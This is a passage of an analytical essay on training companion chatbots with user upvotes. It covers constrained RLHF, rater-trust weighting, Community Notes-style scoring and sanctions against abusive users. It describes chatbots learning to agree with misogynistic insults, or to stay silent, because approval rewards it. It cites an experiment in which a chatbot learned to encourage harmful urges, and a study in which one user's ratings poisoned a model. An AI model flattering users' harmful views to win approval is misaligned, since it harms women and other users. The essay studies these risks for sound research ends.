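The researchers compared this with training that rewarded the model for refusing or complying correctly, and kept the rest of the training the same. Human reviewers judged 90 per cent of the new model's replies safe, against 87 per cent for the other model's. They found the new model's reply more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and less helpful in 30 per cent. The human review used prompts about illicit behaviour, and the helpfulness score didn't come from users' votes.

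The same multiplication would work for approval, with a × safety × approval as the last term of the sum. In the earlier example, approval times safety is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for the affirming reply and 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 for the challenging one, so the challenging reply scores higher whatever weight approval has. If the safety model instead gives the affirming reply 0.7, as it might for a mild fault, that reply's product rises to 0.63. With a weight of 0.3 on safety, the affirming reply then scores higher once approval's weight passes about 0.17, compared with 0.1 under a plain sum or a cut-off at 0.5. Multiplying therefore helps a little when the safety score is wrong, but at OpenAI that score measures compliance with a written policy, and a normalising reply that breaks no rule would get the maximum score.

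### Setting a limit on expected harm

The third method is to maximise approval subject to a limit, d, on average harm:

maximise E[approval] − β × (distance from the original model), subject to E[harm] ≤ d

E means the average over the chatbot's conversations and replies, and β here sets the penalty for straying from the original model. The formula comes from Safe RLHF, a 2023 method that maximised helpfulness where this version has approval. As *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) sets out, training turns the limit into a penalty and works with

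approval − λ × (harm − d)

and adjusts λ as it goes. While average harm is over the limit, λ rises and harm becomes more expensive. In effect the company chooses the limit and training finds the weight.

Suppose the affirming reply has a harm score of 0.8 and the challenging reply 0.1, with the same approval scores as before. The challenging reply scores higher once λ exceeds 0.6 / 0.7, or about 0.86. A limit on average harm, however, still allows some affirming replies. If the chatbot affirms the insult in a share p of cases, average harm is 0.1 + 0.7p, so a limit of 0.2 allows it to affirm in up to one case in seven.

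Limiting average harm across all conversations is much more permissive. Suppose one conversation in a hundred contains an insult to women, and average harm in the others is 0.05. A chatbot that affirmed every one of those insults would have an average harm of 0.0575, which is within a limit of 0.06. A limit on average harm therefore doesn't do what McGlynn and colleagues ask for, since a popular harmful reply can still earn reward while the average stays under the limit. It would come close only if the company set a separate, near-zero limit for each excluded category.

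Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, later tightened the limit to guard against a model meeting it in training by luck. They set some prompts aside and train on the rest, adding a margin for uncertainty to the model's average harm before comparing it with the limit. Then they test the model on the prompts they set aside. If they can't be confident, to a level chosen beforehand, that its true average harm is within the limit, the method returns no model.

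In 30 trials with a small model, the new method never returned an unsafe model. In single runs at each of five limits with a somewhat larger model, Safe RLHF broke the two strictest limits, while the new method met all five. GPT-4 compared replies to 100 prompts and judged the new method's more helpful than Safe RLHF's 55 per cent of the time and less helpful 30 per cent of the time.

The guarantee covers harm as the trained harm model scores it, and it assumes people will keep sending the same mix of prompts. A companion app could easily break that assumption, because a chatbot that agrees with insults may attract more people who want to hear them.

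*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) addresses the averaging of harm across replies. Its method aims to make the new model no more likely than a reference model to exceed any given level of harm, so that many mild replies can't make up for a few terrible ones. How strict this is depends on the reference model, and one that already agrees with insults sets a low standard.

### Choosing which rules to apply

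All three methods need a way to categorise replies or score them for harm. A company could write a long list of rules, but most would be irrelevant to any given reply. For example, "They sure are" and a reply challenging that view would score the same on a rule about cybercrime. Averaging in dozens of such rules shrinks the difference in score that the relevant rule produces.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, pick five rules out of 100 for each pair of replies. A language model scores both replies from 0 to 1 on every rule, and the method chooses the five with the largest total of

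|score of reply A − score of reply B| + γ × (similarity of the rule to the prompt)

where γ sets how much relevance counts. The researchers then trained a small model to predict which five rules to use, so that nobody has to score all 100 each time. The reply with the higher average on the five becomes the preferred one.

Training an existing reward model on only 1,000 pairs labelled in this way raised its score on a standard safety test from 92.7 to 95.1, the highest on the public leaderboard in January 2025. Using all 100 rules gave 93.9, and using five chosen at random gave 93.3. Most of the gain came from a set of 136 questions that a chatbot should decline. On harmless questions that contain alarming words, accuracy fell from 96.4 to 93.2, a milder form of the trade-off in *WildReward*.

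The method is attractive for handling misogyny because a rule against endorsing contempt for women would apply only when two replies differ on it. But the method can choose only from rules that have already been written. GPT-4 drafted these rules, using lists of existing safety categories as examples. Any scheme of curated feedback faces the question of who should write the rules.

### Hard cases

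A novelist asks for a monologue by a man who beats his wife and thinks she provoked him. The chatbot writes a chilling one and the novelist upvotes it. Its wording may be identical to that of a reply that normalises abuse. A classifier that reads the request has a fair chance of telling them apart, since there is a named character and a scene, and the chatbot isn't speaking for itself. But McGlynn and colleagues warn that automated tools struggle to separate a writer revising a manuscript from a user who wants degrading interaction for sexual gratification. If the company wrongly excludes the novelist's votes, its chatbot will gradually get worse at writing villains. If it counts every vote on anything labelled fiction, a user can ask the chatbot to play a friend who shares his opinions of women, and his upvotes will train it to agree with them.

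Adult role-play is harder, because the user's consent and the characters' consent are separate matters. A classifier can detect sex and violence in a scene, but to tell consensual rough sex from rape, it may need to know what the characters agreed to forty messages earlier. McGlynn and colleagues count role-play of rape or incest as simulated abuse even when the user wants it, and they want the government to review whether the law should restrict it. A company that allows such role-play could still leave votes on it out of the reward. Wrongly excluding votes on consensual scenes would leave adults with clumsier role-play, but counting votes on rape scenes by mistake could teach the chatbot to continue after a "no", even when a later user means it.

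The most damaging mistake is to discard ratings from survivors of abuse. Suppose a woman repeats what her former partner used to call her, and the chatbot answers well. A classifier that reacts to words will detect slurs and violence and exclude her upvote. The company would then lose ratings from some of the people best placed to judge answers about abuse. A classifier can avoid much of this by focusing on the chatbot's reply. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), the best classifier was hardly better than chance at spotting harmful exchanges when given only the user's message, and gained almost all its ability from the reply.

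Only 3.6 per cent of the exchanges in that study's test were harmful, so false alarms are a serious problem. In 1,000 such exchanges, a classifier that catches 90 per cent of harmful replies and wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless ones would flag about 32 harmful replies and 48 harmless ones. Most of the excluded votes would then be on harmless replies, and if those replies came mostly from conversations with survivors, the chatbot would get worse at talking to survivors.

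Bitter jokes can also contain insults. For example, a woman comes home from a bad date and types, "Men are bastards, I'm marrying the cat." The chatbot offers to plan the wedding, and she marks the reply "funny". Strictly, the chatbot has let an insult to men pass. A classifier can't reliably distinguish bitterness from belief in a single line, and people often can't either. A mistake in either direction does little harm here. The rest of the conversation is a better guide to what the user believes than the joke is, and a company could exclude votes on jokes in conversations that also contain abuse.

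Exclusion works worst when the chatbot should have objected but stayed silent. If it helps with an abusive text message without objecting, its reply contains nothing for a classifier to detect. The classifier could look for a slur in the user's message and no objection in the answer, but it would then also flag a lot of useful help.

Excluding open agreement from reward may even make silence more common. Suppose users would give agreement an approval score of 0.9, silence 0.8 and a challenge 0.3. If the company sets the score for agreement to zero, silence has the highest score. Silence is better than endorsement, but McGlynn and colleagues would still call it normalising. Ignoring approval scores for the whole conversation removes silence's advantage. Whether the chatbot then objects depends on what the helpfulness and safety scores reward.

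### Whether companies should exclude these votes

The case for exclusion, which McGlynn and colleagues make only in pieces, comes to this:

1. Normalising replies do harm.
2. A company can recognise them well enough to act.
3. A user's approval gives no reason to reinforce them.
4. So a company should keep approval from reinforcing them.

There is little evidence for the first premise. McGlynn and colleagues argue that repetition makes abuse seem ordinary, and that people take a chatbot's word seriously because it sounds caring or authoritative. In their chapter on normalising, they support this with examples and reasoning but do not measure anyone's attitudes to women. They point out that the case for Britain's ban on pornography depicting rape rested partly on "cultural harm" of this kind, but that shows only that lawmakers accepted the idea. In the nearest experimental evidence, Cheng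 and colleagues found that one flattering conversation made people surer they were right in a quarrel and less willing to make up. However, they studied quarrels in general and measured only the immediate effects.

How much evidence is needed depends on the action it is meant to justify. A plausible account of the harm seems enough to exclude a reply from reward. Ignoring an upvote takes nothing from the user, and the company loses very little information, since it already knows that people who insult women like to hear agreement. Banning a user or prosecuting a company on the same evidence would be hard to defend.

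The second premise is the weakest. A classifier does not catch harms that its policy leaves out, and it also misses a considerable share of those it is meant to catch. The judge that Lee and colleagues tested passed, with high confidence, 30 of 267 replies (11.2 per cent) that people had labelled harmful. Its criterion was whether a reply meaningfully helped to cause harm, and a reply that agreed with an insult might not meet it.

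Adding a second classifier helps less than it would if classifiers made independent errors. Two other safety classifiers each missed about half of the same 30 replies, whereas independent errors would have given about three in common. Lee and colleagues also took ten harmful replies that the judge had confidently passed during training and showed them to other language models, including some of the most capable. No model caught more than one.

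McGlynn and colleagues propose treating violence against women as a separate harm category and tracking how a conversation develops. This would deal with the gaps in policy, and perhaps with long role-plays in which no single message looks bad, but it wouldn't remove the blind spots. The case for exclusion has to be that imperfect exclusion is better than none. Lee and colleagues' graded reward supports this, because harm fell overall even though a growing share of the remaining harm was in replies that the judge passed. But nothing in their reward encouraged harm, whereas users' approval did in Williams and colleagues' experiment, and the chatbot learned harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that the filter let through. A company that excludes the harmful replies it can recognise should therefore also give users' approval little weight when rewarding the rest.

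The objection to the third premise is that companies would be overriding adults' choices. An adult may prefer a coarse companion that shares his views, and it isn't obvious that a technology company should decide which of his lawful opinions a chatbot treats sympathetically. This objection has some force, particularly for fiction and role-play, where it's hard to identify anyone else affected by a particular scene.

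The objection is weaker against exclusion than against a ban, since the user can still say what he likes and rate the answer as he likes. A better reply is that a vote used in training is a choice on behalf of other people. If his upvotes make the chatbot more likely to agree that women are bitches, it may also say so to a teenager, or to a woman who has just left a violent husband. An adult's right to choose his own company doesn't include choosing other people's. A developer could partly meet the objection by letting his votes shape only his own companion. That would protect other users but not his girlfriend, because the companion would keep telling him he's right about women.

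In Live Science's *AI chatbots are turbocharging violence against women and girls*, Yvonne McDermott Rees, one of the six researchers behind *Invisible No More*, argues that abuse follows from how companies build their chatbots and what they optimise them to do, although companies tend to describe it as "user misuse", for which the user is responsible. She adds that much of the harm falls on society at large. Training on votes is a good example. The user is responsible for the insult and the upvote, but the company decides to train on the upvote, which teaches the chatbot to agree next time.

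### What companies have to disclose

None of the laws and standards that McGlynn and colleagues review requires a company to publish how it weighs ratings or which replies it excludes. They cover the law in England and Wales up to 9 March 2026.

Britain's Online Safety Act covers a chatbot only if it is part of a service where users share content, a search service or a pornographic one. The risk assessments it requires cover illegal content and content harmful to children, but not a chatbot's lawful agreement with an insult. The largest services must also assess how likely adults are to come across abusive content, including content that incites hatred on grounds of sex, and must help them limit how much of it they see. For a chatbot built into X or Snapchat, this assessment must cover the design of the service, so it could reasonably include training on votes. But the duty exists to protect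 users who don't want to see such content, rather than those who want it and upvote it.

Ofcom, the regulator, has published detailed guidance on violence against women and girls, but companies are free to ignore it. An amendment that Baroness Kidron tabled on 9 March 2026 would make it an offence to supply a chatbot that produces illegal content or content harmful to children. The amendment wouldn't cover most normalising replies to adults either.

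The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to assess risks that include gender-based violence, but most chatbots fall outside it. The AI Act is more relevant because it requires makers of general-purpose models to record what they designed a model to optimise for. Regulators can ask to see this record, but the public gets only a summary of the training content.

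The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers has been working on a voluntary industry standard for companion AI. McGlynn and colleagues expected it in 2026, with guidance that companion chatbots should not normalise unethical behaviour. A company could follow that guidance without disclosing how it treats upvotes.

McGlynn and colleagues propose an AI Safety Act that would require companies to publish risk assessments, specifications of model behaviour, safety test results and assessments of the effect on violence against women. The list doesn't include feedback weights, which appear only in the recommendations to companies, and companies can decline those.

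Companies have more reason to keep filters secret than exclusions from reward, because a user who knows exactly what a filter blocks can word messages to avoid it. Users who learn that upvotes on endorsements of violence don't count can do little with that knowledge except stop upvoting them. A company could therefore safely publish the categories it excludes, even if it kept the classifier's exact threshold secret. It would also need to say whether the exclusions apply to its A/B tests.

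## Weighting ratings by trust in the rater

*Rater weighting* gives a rating more weight when the user's other ratings and messages look trustworthy. A classifier often can't tell whether a borderline reply normalises abuse, but the company also knows who upvoted the reply and what else that person has upvoted. This history helps because people who give bad ratings tend to give more than one. For example, a doubtful upvote is probably bad if it comes from someone who has already marked nine insults as harmless.

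In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned partly from the people who talked to it. Users got it to post racist and misogynistic messages, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. Deliberate manipulation is still a risk. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Hypnosis* that a single ordinary user's ratings could lastingly change how a model behaves for everyone.

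### Judging a rating by the user's record

In 2022, Ju and colleagues at Meta built a test called SafetyMix to compare ways of spotting bad raters. Their classifier was tiny by present standards, so its error rates are outdated, but later methods use the same logic.

The test used short messages written by crowdworkers, each with a known correct label of safe or unsafe. The researchers assigned them to simulated users, about ten each. Half the users were helpers, who labelled every message correctly, and half were trolls, who gave the wrong label 80 per cent of the time. A classifier then learned from 200 of these labels to tell safe messages from unsafe ones.

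To find the bad labels, the researchers split the data into parts, trained a model on all but one part, and used it to predict the labels in the remaining part. They treated a label as suspect if the model's prediction differed from it. The simplest method removed each suspect label, whoever had given it. A harsher one removed everything from any user whose labels were suspect too often. A third removed the worst users entirely, then removed the suspect labels from everyone else.

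The fourth method gives each rating a soft score:

score(x) = α × f(x) + (1 − α) × g(the user's other examples)

Here f(x) is the probability that the model gives to the label the user chose, and g is the average of f over the same user's other labels. The setting α decides how much the rating itself counts against the user's record. (The paper describes α = 0 as the setting that ignores the record, but in the formula as printed that is α = 1.)

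Suppose α is 0.5 and the method drops any rating that scores below 0.5. A user marks a message as safe, and the model gives that label a 40 per cent chance of being right, so f is 0.4. If the user's other labels average 0.2, the score is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3, and the method drops the rating. If they average 0.9, the score is 0.65, and the method keeps it.

The table gives the classifier's error rate after each remedy. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

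| Method | Ordinary trolls | Trolls who send only disguised abuse |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 31% | 21% |
| Removing single examples | 19% | 31% |
| Removing whole users | 23% | 38% |
| Doing both | 12% | 28% |
| Soft score | 15% | 30% |
| Perfect detection | 8% | 5% |

Against ordinary trolls, the two best methods both combined the rating with the user's record. Removing whole users did worse than removing single examples, because even these trolls gave the right label one time in five, and removing the user discarded those labels too. Only 54 per cent of the examples the best method removed should have been removed. A company with millions of ratings could accept that loss, provided the good ratings it lost didn't come mostly from one kind of user.

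### Users who send only disguised abuse

The last column of the table shows the results for users whom Ju and colleagues call "gaslight trolls". These users send only unsafe messages, worded to be hard for a program to recognise, and mark every one as safe. Against them, all four methods did worse than having no defence. A fifth method, which softened suspect labels instead of removing them, did only as well as having no defence.

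The researchers suspect that part of the problem was that the data contained no correctly labelled examples of disguised abuse. That can't be the whole explanation, since perfect detection cut the error to 5 per cent without adding any. Removing whole users gave an especially odd result. According to the paper's own detection figures, this method removed only messages from trolls and caught 63 per cent of them, yet the classifier did far worse than when nothing was removed.

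Gaslight trolls look a lot like people who enjoy a chatbot's abusive replies. A man who opens a companion app to insult women and hear it agree will consistently upvote replies that normalise the abuse, many of which contain no slur that a program could catch. If the model can't detect what is wrong with those replies, his consistent record will make him look trustworthy.

An upvote on a harmful reply could look more trustworthy if the model that judges ratings learned from votes in similar conversations. Most people who vote on harmful replies may be users who want them. A model trained on their votes will predict an upvote, so an upvote will look trustworthy and a flag on the same kind of reply will look suspect.

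Unlike gaslight trolls, who label messages they wrote, seekers rate what the chatbot wrote. Some of the differences between the two groups help the company. A seeker's own messages are often openly abusive, so the company can judge him by those even where it can't judge the reply. He may also downvote replies that challenge him, and a safety model has a better chance of recognising those downvotes as wrong. Seekers are also presumably a much smaller share of an app's users than the half that SafetyMix assumed, though perhaps not of the people who vote on these replies.

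A seeker is also harder to catch because he may ask for recipes and jokes too, and rate those answers sensibly. In the worked case, the user whose other labels average 0.9 could easily be such a seeker, and his sensible ratings of recipes would give weight to his upvote on "They sure are". The company could avoid this by keeping a separate record for each kind of conversation, but each record would be based on fewer ratings.

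### Bad raters who agree with one another

All of these methods assume that most ratings are honest, because the model that checks a user's labels is trained on everyone else's. Ilagan (2023) tried a method that can work even when most raters are hostile, in *Learning to love diligent trolls*. The method comes from essay marking, where some examiners are stricter than others.

Several users rate each message. A statistical model then sorts the messages into two groups and estimates how each user tends to label each group. The model uses only the ratings, not the text of the messages. In the experiments, 50 simulated users rated 200 messages, with five users rating each message, and up to 90 per cent of the users were trolls.

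"Diligent" trolls deliberately gave the wrong label, in one version 95 per cent of the time. When nine in ten users did this, a majority vote was nearly always wrong, but Ilagan's method recovered the correct labels with high accuracy. A rater who is wrong 95 per cent of the time is as informative as one who is right that often, once the method can tell them apart. "Lazy" trolls instead chose at random 95 per cent of the time, so they were right 52.5 per cent of the time. Their ratings carried almost no information, and when they made up 90 per cent of users, the method did badly, sometimes worse than a majority vote.

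The ratings alone can't show which group of users is right. Suppose 45 users call one set of messages safe and the other set unsafe, while five users say the reverse. The ratings would be the same whether the 45 were helpers and the five were trolls or the other way around, so telling which is true takes outside knowledge. Ilagan concedes that "trust has to be put somewhere" and assumes that the larger set of messages is the safe one, reasoning that any decent chatbot produces safe replies more than half the time.

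This assumption is reasonable for a chatbot's replies as a whole but could easily be wrong for its replies to abuse. In the Reddit screenshots that Chu and colleagues collected, companion chatbots played along with most of the sexual and violent messages. If a company applied the method only to conversations like those, the method might label replies that normalise abuse as safe and the users who enjoy them as helpers.

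A small sample of replies labelled by trained reviewers is a better source of outside knowledge. If raters are right either 95 per cent or 5 per cent of the time, and a rater agrees with the reviewers on all three replies checked, the odds that the rater is reliable are nearly 7,000 to 1. Real users are less consistent. If they are right either 70 per cent or 30 per cent of the time, the same three agreements give odds of only about 13 to 1, so the reviewers would have to check more replies.

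The bigger obstacle is that the method needs several people to rate the same reply. In a companion app, this would mean showing one user's private conversation to others, a privacy problem Ilagan acknowledges. The method also can't use ratings from anyone who always gives the same label, such as people who upvote replies they like and ignore the rest.

### What Meta found in live ratings

In a small sample of conversations with BlenderBot 3, Ju and colleagues identified bad messages more accurately when they also looked at the sender's other messages. The sample contained no ratings, so this tests whether a program can spot rude or careless people, but not whether those people give bad ratings.

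Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, used 94,428 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of the same chatbot to train a successor, BlenderBot 3x. They called a conversation adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5 per cent of its messages. About a quarter of the 227,637 conversations met this definition.

Users in the adversarial conversations gave a thumbs-up to 1.5 per cent of the chatbot's messages, against 2.6 per cent in ordinary conversations. This is some evidence against the fear that abusive users' likes will outweigh everyone else's. But BlenderBot 3 was a research prototype that blocked replies its safety classifier labelled unsafe, so these users may have found little to like. They would find more to like in a companion app that agrees with them.

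Likes in adversarial conversations were also somewhat informative. Crowdworkers judged 80.9 per cent of the liked replies to be good, compared with 76.6 per cent of the replies that nobody had rated. In ordinary conversations, the figures were 91.7 and 84.8 per cent. Xu and colleagues conclude that much of the feedback from people who behave badly may still be genuine. Flags were not very reliable, since crowdworkers thought 46 per cent of the replies that users had marked "inappropriate" were good.

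Removing the worst raters evidently didn't turn users' ratings into good safety labels. The method that drops whole users raised the reward model's accuracy from 80.7 to 82.0 per cent, but a reward model trained on crowdworkers' labels reached 88.8 per cent with about a quarter as many ratings. Adding the cleaned-up user ratings to the crowdworkers' labels raised that slightly, to 89.2 per cent, but lowered accuracy on a separate test of telling safe messages from unsafe ones from 90.4 to 87.6 per cent.

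Training the chatbot on the reward model's judgements didn't make it safer either. In a small version of BlenderBot, the share of safe replies in the most hostile conversations fell from 64.2 to 59.8 per cent. The researchers then took conversations where the chatbot had said something unsafe and trained it to politely change the subject instead, while also training it not to do so in harmless conversations. After this, more than 99 per cent of its replies in the hostile conversations were safe, according to the classifier that scored them. The improvement came from showing the model what to say and had little to do with trust in raters.

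For the full-sized BlenderBot 3x, Xu and colleagues used the reward model and a safety classifier to identify good replies, then discarded those sent to users who wrote unsafe messages. In harmless conversations, crowdworkers judged 94.4 per cent of the new chatbot's replies to be good, up from 85.3 per cent. The researchers didn't report results for a version trained without discarding replies based on the user, so it's unclear whether that step helped.

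The rule also works poorly for misogyny. If a user insults women and the chatbot challenges him well, the rule discards the reply because of who received it. A company following the rule would lose many of its best examples of how to answer abuse, including some replies to survivors who quote the abuse.

### Annotators who disagree

Most recent work on unreliable ratings concerns paid annotators, several of whom compare the same two replies. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, point out that standard training treats a 3–2 vote like a 5–0 vote. Their method first guesses which reply in each pair is better and uses those guesses to estimate how reliable each annotator is. It then uses the reliability estimates to improve the guesses, and repeats the process until both settle.

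It then gives each pair a weight. If p is the share of the vote for one reply, with reliable annotators counting for more, agreement is

s = 1 + p × log₂(p) + (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

A unanimous vote gives s = 1. A 3–2 vote among equally reliable annotators gives about 0.03, which would give the pair almost no weight in training. The researchers found that using s directly worked poorly, so they rescale it, for example to ½(tanh(s) + 1). This gives the unanimous pair a weight of 0.88 and the divided pair 0.51, so the model still learns a fair amount from pairs on which annotators disagree.

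The gains were modest. On a test of difficult questions, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained in the usual way beat a reference model 43.7 per cent of the time, and the new method raised this to 46.6 per cent. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the new method lowered the win rate from 78.2 to 77.1 per cent. The largest improvements came where the usual training had gone badly wrong. In one case, a model's win rate was 32 per cent before either kind of training, 12 per cent after the usual training and 26 per cent after the new method. The experiments covered only judgements of helpfulness and included no deliberately hostile raters.

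A chatbot company would struggle to calculate reliable trust scores for its users, because app users rate far less than annotators do. Huang and colleagues found that the annotators with the lowest scores had mostly labelled very few pairs, so their scores reflected too little data more than carelessness. BlenderBot 3 received about one rating for every 29 replies. At that rate, an average user would have had to read about 290 replies to leave ten ratings, the number each SafetyMix user provided. Meta AI's users gave hearts to about one reply in a thousand, so an average user would have to read about 10,000 replies to leave ten.

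Outside researchers can't easily check how well such scores would work. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that datasets of human preferences don't reliably include rater IDs, which are needed to link ratings by the same person. A company whose users log in has these IDs.

### Counting agreement between people who usually disagree

Instead of scoring users for trust, a company could favour replies that appeal to people who usually disagree. Community Notes works like this. It lets users of X write notes correcting or adding context to posts, and publishes a note only if raters who have tended to disagree in the past both find it helpful. As Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, explain, the core of the system predicts each rating as

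rating = μ + i(user) + i(note) + f(user) × f(note)

Here μ is the general level of ratings and i(user) is how generous that user is. The two f terms place users and notes on a line, so their product is positive when user and note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The remaining term, i(note), measures how helpful people find the note after allowing for its appeal to one side. X uses this number to decide whether to publish the note.

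The table applies the idea to a chatbot's possible answers to an insult to women. The figures are invented, and seekers make up 90 per cent of the raters. Seekers are at one end of the line and everybody else is at the other, so if both groups are equally generous, the cross-group score is the midpoint between their ratings.

| Reply | Seekers who like it | Others who like it | Plain average | Cross-group score |
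|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the insult | 80% | 10% | 73% | 45% |
| Challenges it | 30% | 80% | 35% | 55% |
| Ignores it | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% |

The plain average favours agreement. The cross-group score ranks the challenge above agreement even though nine raters in ten are seekers, which no reasonable extra weight on flags could reliably achieve. But silence scores higher than both because neither group minds it much. Silence can also win when a company excludes only open agreement from reward. Li and colleagues have a similar worry, that models trained to pass this test will settle on a bland, "optimally inoffensive" style. Cross-group scoring is therefore a promising defence against open endorsement of abuse, but a bad way to teach a chatbot to object.

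It also needs both groups to rate the same reply, which doesn't happen in private chats. To get round this when training language models, Li and colleagues propose having a reward model predict how various kinds of people would rate a text. The company would then combine the predictions into a cross-group score. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) had already used a similar reward model, which took a question, one person's opinion and a proposed consensus statement, and scored how well the statement would suit that person. The researchers had first removed the ratings of people they considered unreliable.

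In a companion app, such a model could estimate what a man's girlfriend would think of the chatbot's answer to him, without showing her the conversation. For the estimate to be accurate, the company would have to pay or invite people like her to rate replies to abusive messages, since they would rarely see such messages in their own chats.

X already uses a program that writes Community Notes with both the general Grok 4.20 model and a version of Grok with extra training on Community Notes data (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026, *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*). In June 2026, the program wrote 52 per cent of the notes that X showed as helpful, and human raters still decided which notes appeared. The figure covers both models, so we can't tell from it how much the extra training contributed. Correcting a false claim in public is also much easier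 than answering an insult in private, because people on both sides can see the note and check its sources.

Cross-group scores depend on which disagreement the system measures. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted the Community Notes model to 212.9 million ratings and found that raters differ along at least two lines. The first is left against right, and the second seems to be trust in institutions. They looked at heavily rated notes that barely divided people politically. X published 71.5 per cent of those that didn't divide people on the second line either, but only 11.7 per cent of those that divided them most. A model with a single line registers the divisive notes as less helpful and loses the fact that one group supports them. (Some may really have been less helpful, as the researchers acknowledge.)

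The same problem could let misogynistic replies through. Suppose an app's raters are mostly men and divided mainly by politics. If a joke about rape amused men on both the left and the right, the system would count that as agreement across a divide. It would treat women's dislike of the joke as ordinary unpopularity, which would hardly lower the score because few women are rating. The company would have to set the system to treat the difference between people who enjoy contempt for women and people who don't as an important division.

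Requiring agreement doesn't remove the need to trust raters either. Andreou and Sirivianos cite simulations by Truong and colleagues in which small coordinated groups could manipulate which notes appeared. They also cite Alimohammadi and colleagues, who argue that the system pushes minority raters towards the majority's view and who prefer weighting people by their demonstrated reliability. Those weights would again be trust scores, and they raise the question of what makes someone a reliable judge of insults.

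### Users who sincerely enjoy abuse

A troll in SafetyMix labels an unsafe message as safe. A user who upvotes the reply "They sure are" may not be saying anything false, because the app asked whether he liked the reply and he did.

The usual statistics have no good way to represent him. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the standard model assumes all raters share the same underlying preferences, when in fact they differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency. One correction is to give each rater a consistency, c:

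P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−c × (r(A) − r(B))))

A rater with c = 1 follows the standard formula, one with c = 0 chooses at random, and one with c = −1 tends to prefer the lower-scoring reply. This covers raters who are careless or dishonest. The man who enjoys abuse is neither, because he differs in r, the scores he would give the replies. If the company fits a single c to him anyway, his sensible votes on recipes raise it and his votes on insults lower it, so he appears careless.

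This confusion can also penalize raters who are right to object. The reliability scores in Huang and colleagues' method assume that each pair of replies has a "latent true preference", which the method infers from the raters' votes. If most raters enjoy jokes about rape, the method will treat the jokes as good and lower the reliability score of a woman who keeps objecting to them.

Some upvotes on abusive replies are insincere, because people test chatbots out of boredom or to get a screenshot. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that a rating may reflect a stable preference, a weak one that depends on how the question was put, or no preference at all, and that researchers don't yet have tools to tell which. If a company can identify insincere votes, it can discount them on statistical grounds alone. But some users do sincerely approve of harmful replies. Sharma and colleagues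 found above-average ratings even in conversations where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, although those ratings covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a better answer.

The company can treat the man's record as evidence about the reply without pretending that he is unreliable. Suppose a classifier gives a borderline reply a 20 per cent chance of being normalising, and users with his record upvote normalising replies five times as often as other replies. His upvote then raises the odds from 1:4 to 5:4, or about 56 per cent, and the company might exclude the reply from reward on that basis. It could still count his votes on recipes in full. Ignoring those too would protect nobody and would be closer to penalising him without his knowledge.

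Using a rater's record, even modestly, requires the company to decide first which replies are abusive, because otherwise it can't interpret the record. The ratings can show that one group of users enjoys hearing women insulted and another group hates it, but they can't show which group is right. To give the first group's ratings less weight, the company has to judge that contempt for women is wrong, or at least that a chatbot shouldn't learn it. It should be prepared to defend that judgement openly instead of calling it noise reduction.

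## Sanctions on abusive users

A *sanction* is a penalty that a company imposes on a user for abusive conduct, such as a warning, the loss of a feature, an ended chat or a ban. The user will usually notice a sanction, and it may give him a reason to stop. If the company only ignores his upvotes quietly, he has no reason to change his behavior.

A sanction can affect training by reducing the amount of abuse in the data, because the user writes less of it or leaves, and by reducing the weight of the user's ratings. It can easily do one without the other.

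Suppose a man insults women 20 times a week (the figures here are invented). His chatbot agrees half the time, and he upvotes one in five of those replies, which makes two upvotes a week. If a warning halves his insults, he gives one upvote a week, and it still counts in full. If the company bans him after ten weeks, the 20 upvotes he has already given stay in the training data unless somebody removes them. The company could also delete those upvotes without sanctioning him, which would protect the next model.

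Bans would have to remove many users to change which replies training favours. In the invented example above, upvotes on normalising replies outnumber flags once seekers account for more than two thirds of the showings. If seekers account for 90 per cent, the company would have to prevent more than three quarters of their showings for flags to equal upvotes. Even that might not be enough, since the chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained learned to encourage harmful urges when only 2 per cent of its simulated users rewarded it for doing so.

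### Replika's Relationship Bond

In an old blog post on safety, Replika announced that it was working on a tool called Relationship Bond. The tool would measure users' overall attitude and behaviour towards their Replikas and "reward them for good practices". The company hoped people would treat their Replikas more like friends, and that the Bond would help guide later training.

McGlynn and colleagues describe the Bond as a tool that will penalise users for mistreating the model. In the post, Replika mostly discusses rewards. The closest it comes to a penalty is saying that kindness will help a Replika develop and mistreatment will have the opposite effect. Users might well find a duller companion punishing, but the company doesn't mention warnings, lost features or bans.

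McGlynn and colleagues also call the Bond a form of content-sensitive weighting "in principle". This seems generous, because the Bond would depend on the user's behaviour, not on what the rated reply says. They do identify its main weakness, which is that users could still reward normalising replies with upvotes.

Replika never explained how the Bond would guide training. The company might have given more weight to ratings from kind users, trained only on their conversations, or hoped that politer users would produce better data. Any of these would depend on how people treat the chatbot, so a man who adores his Replika could get an excellent score even if he tells it that women are bitches. Most of the abuse in *ConvAbuse* was aimed at the chatbot, and a score like this could detect much of it, but it would miss the kind of remark that led to "They sure are".

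An overall score can also hide abuse by averaging it with affection. *Men are creating AI girlfriends, verbally abusing them, and bragging about it* (Taylor, 2022, *Fortune*) describes a Reddit user who alternated between insulting his Replika girlfriend, pretending to hit her, and coming back to beg for forgiveness. His apologies could easily count as kindness.

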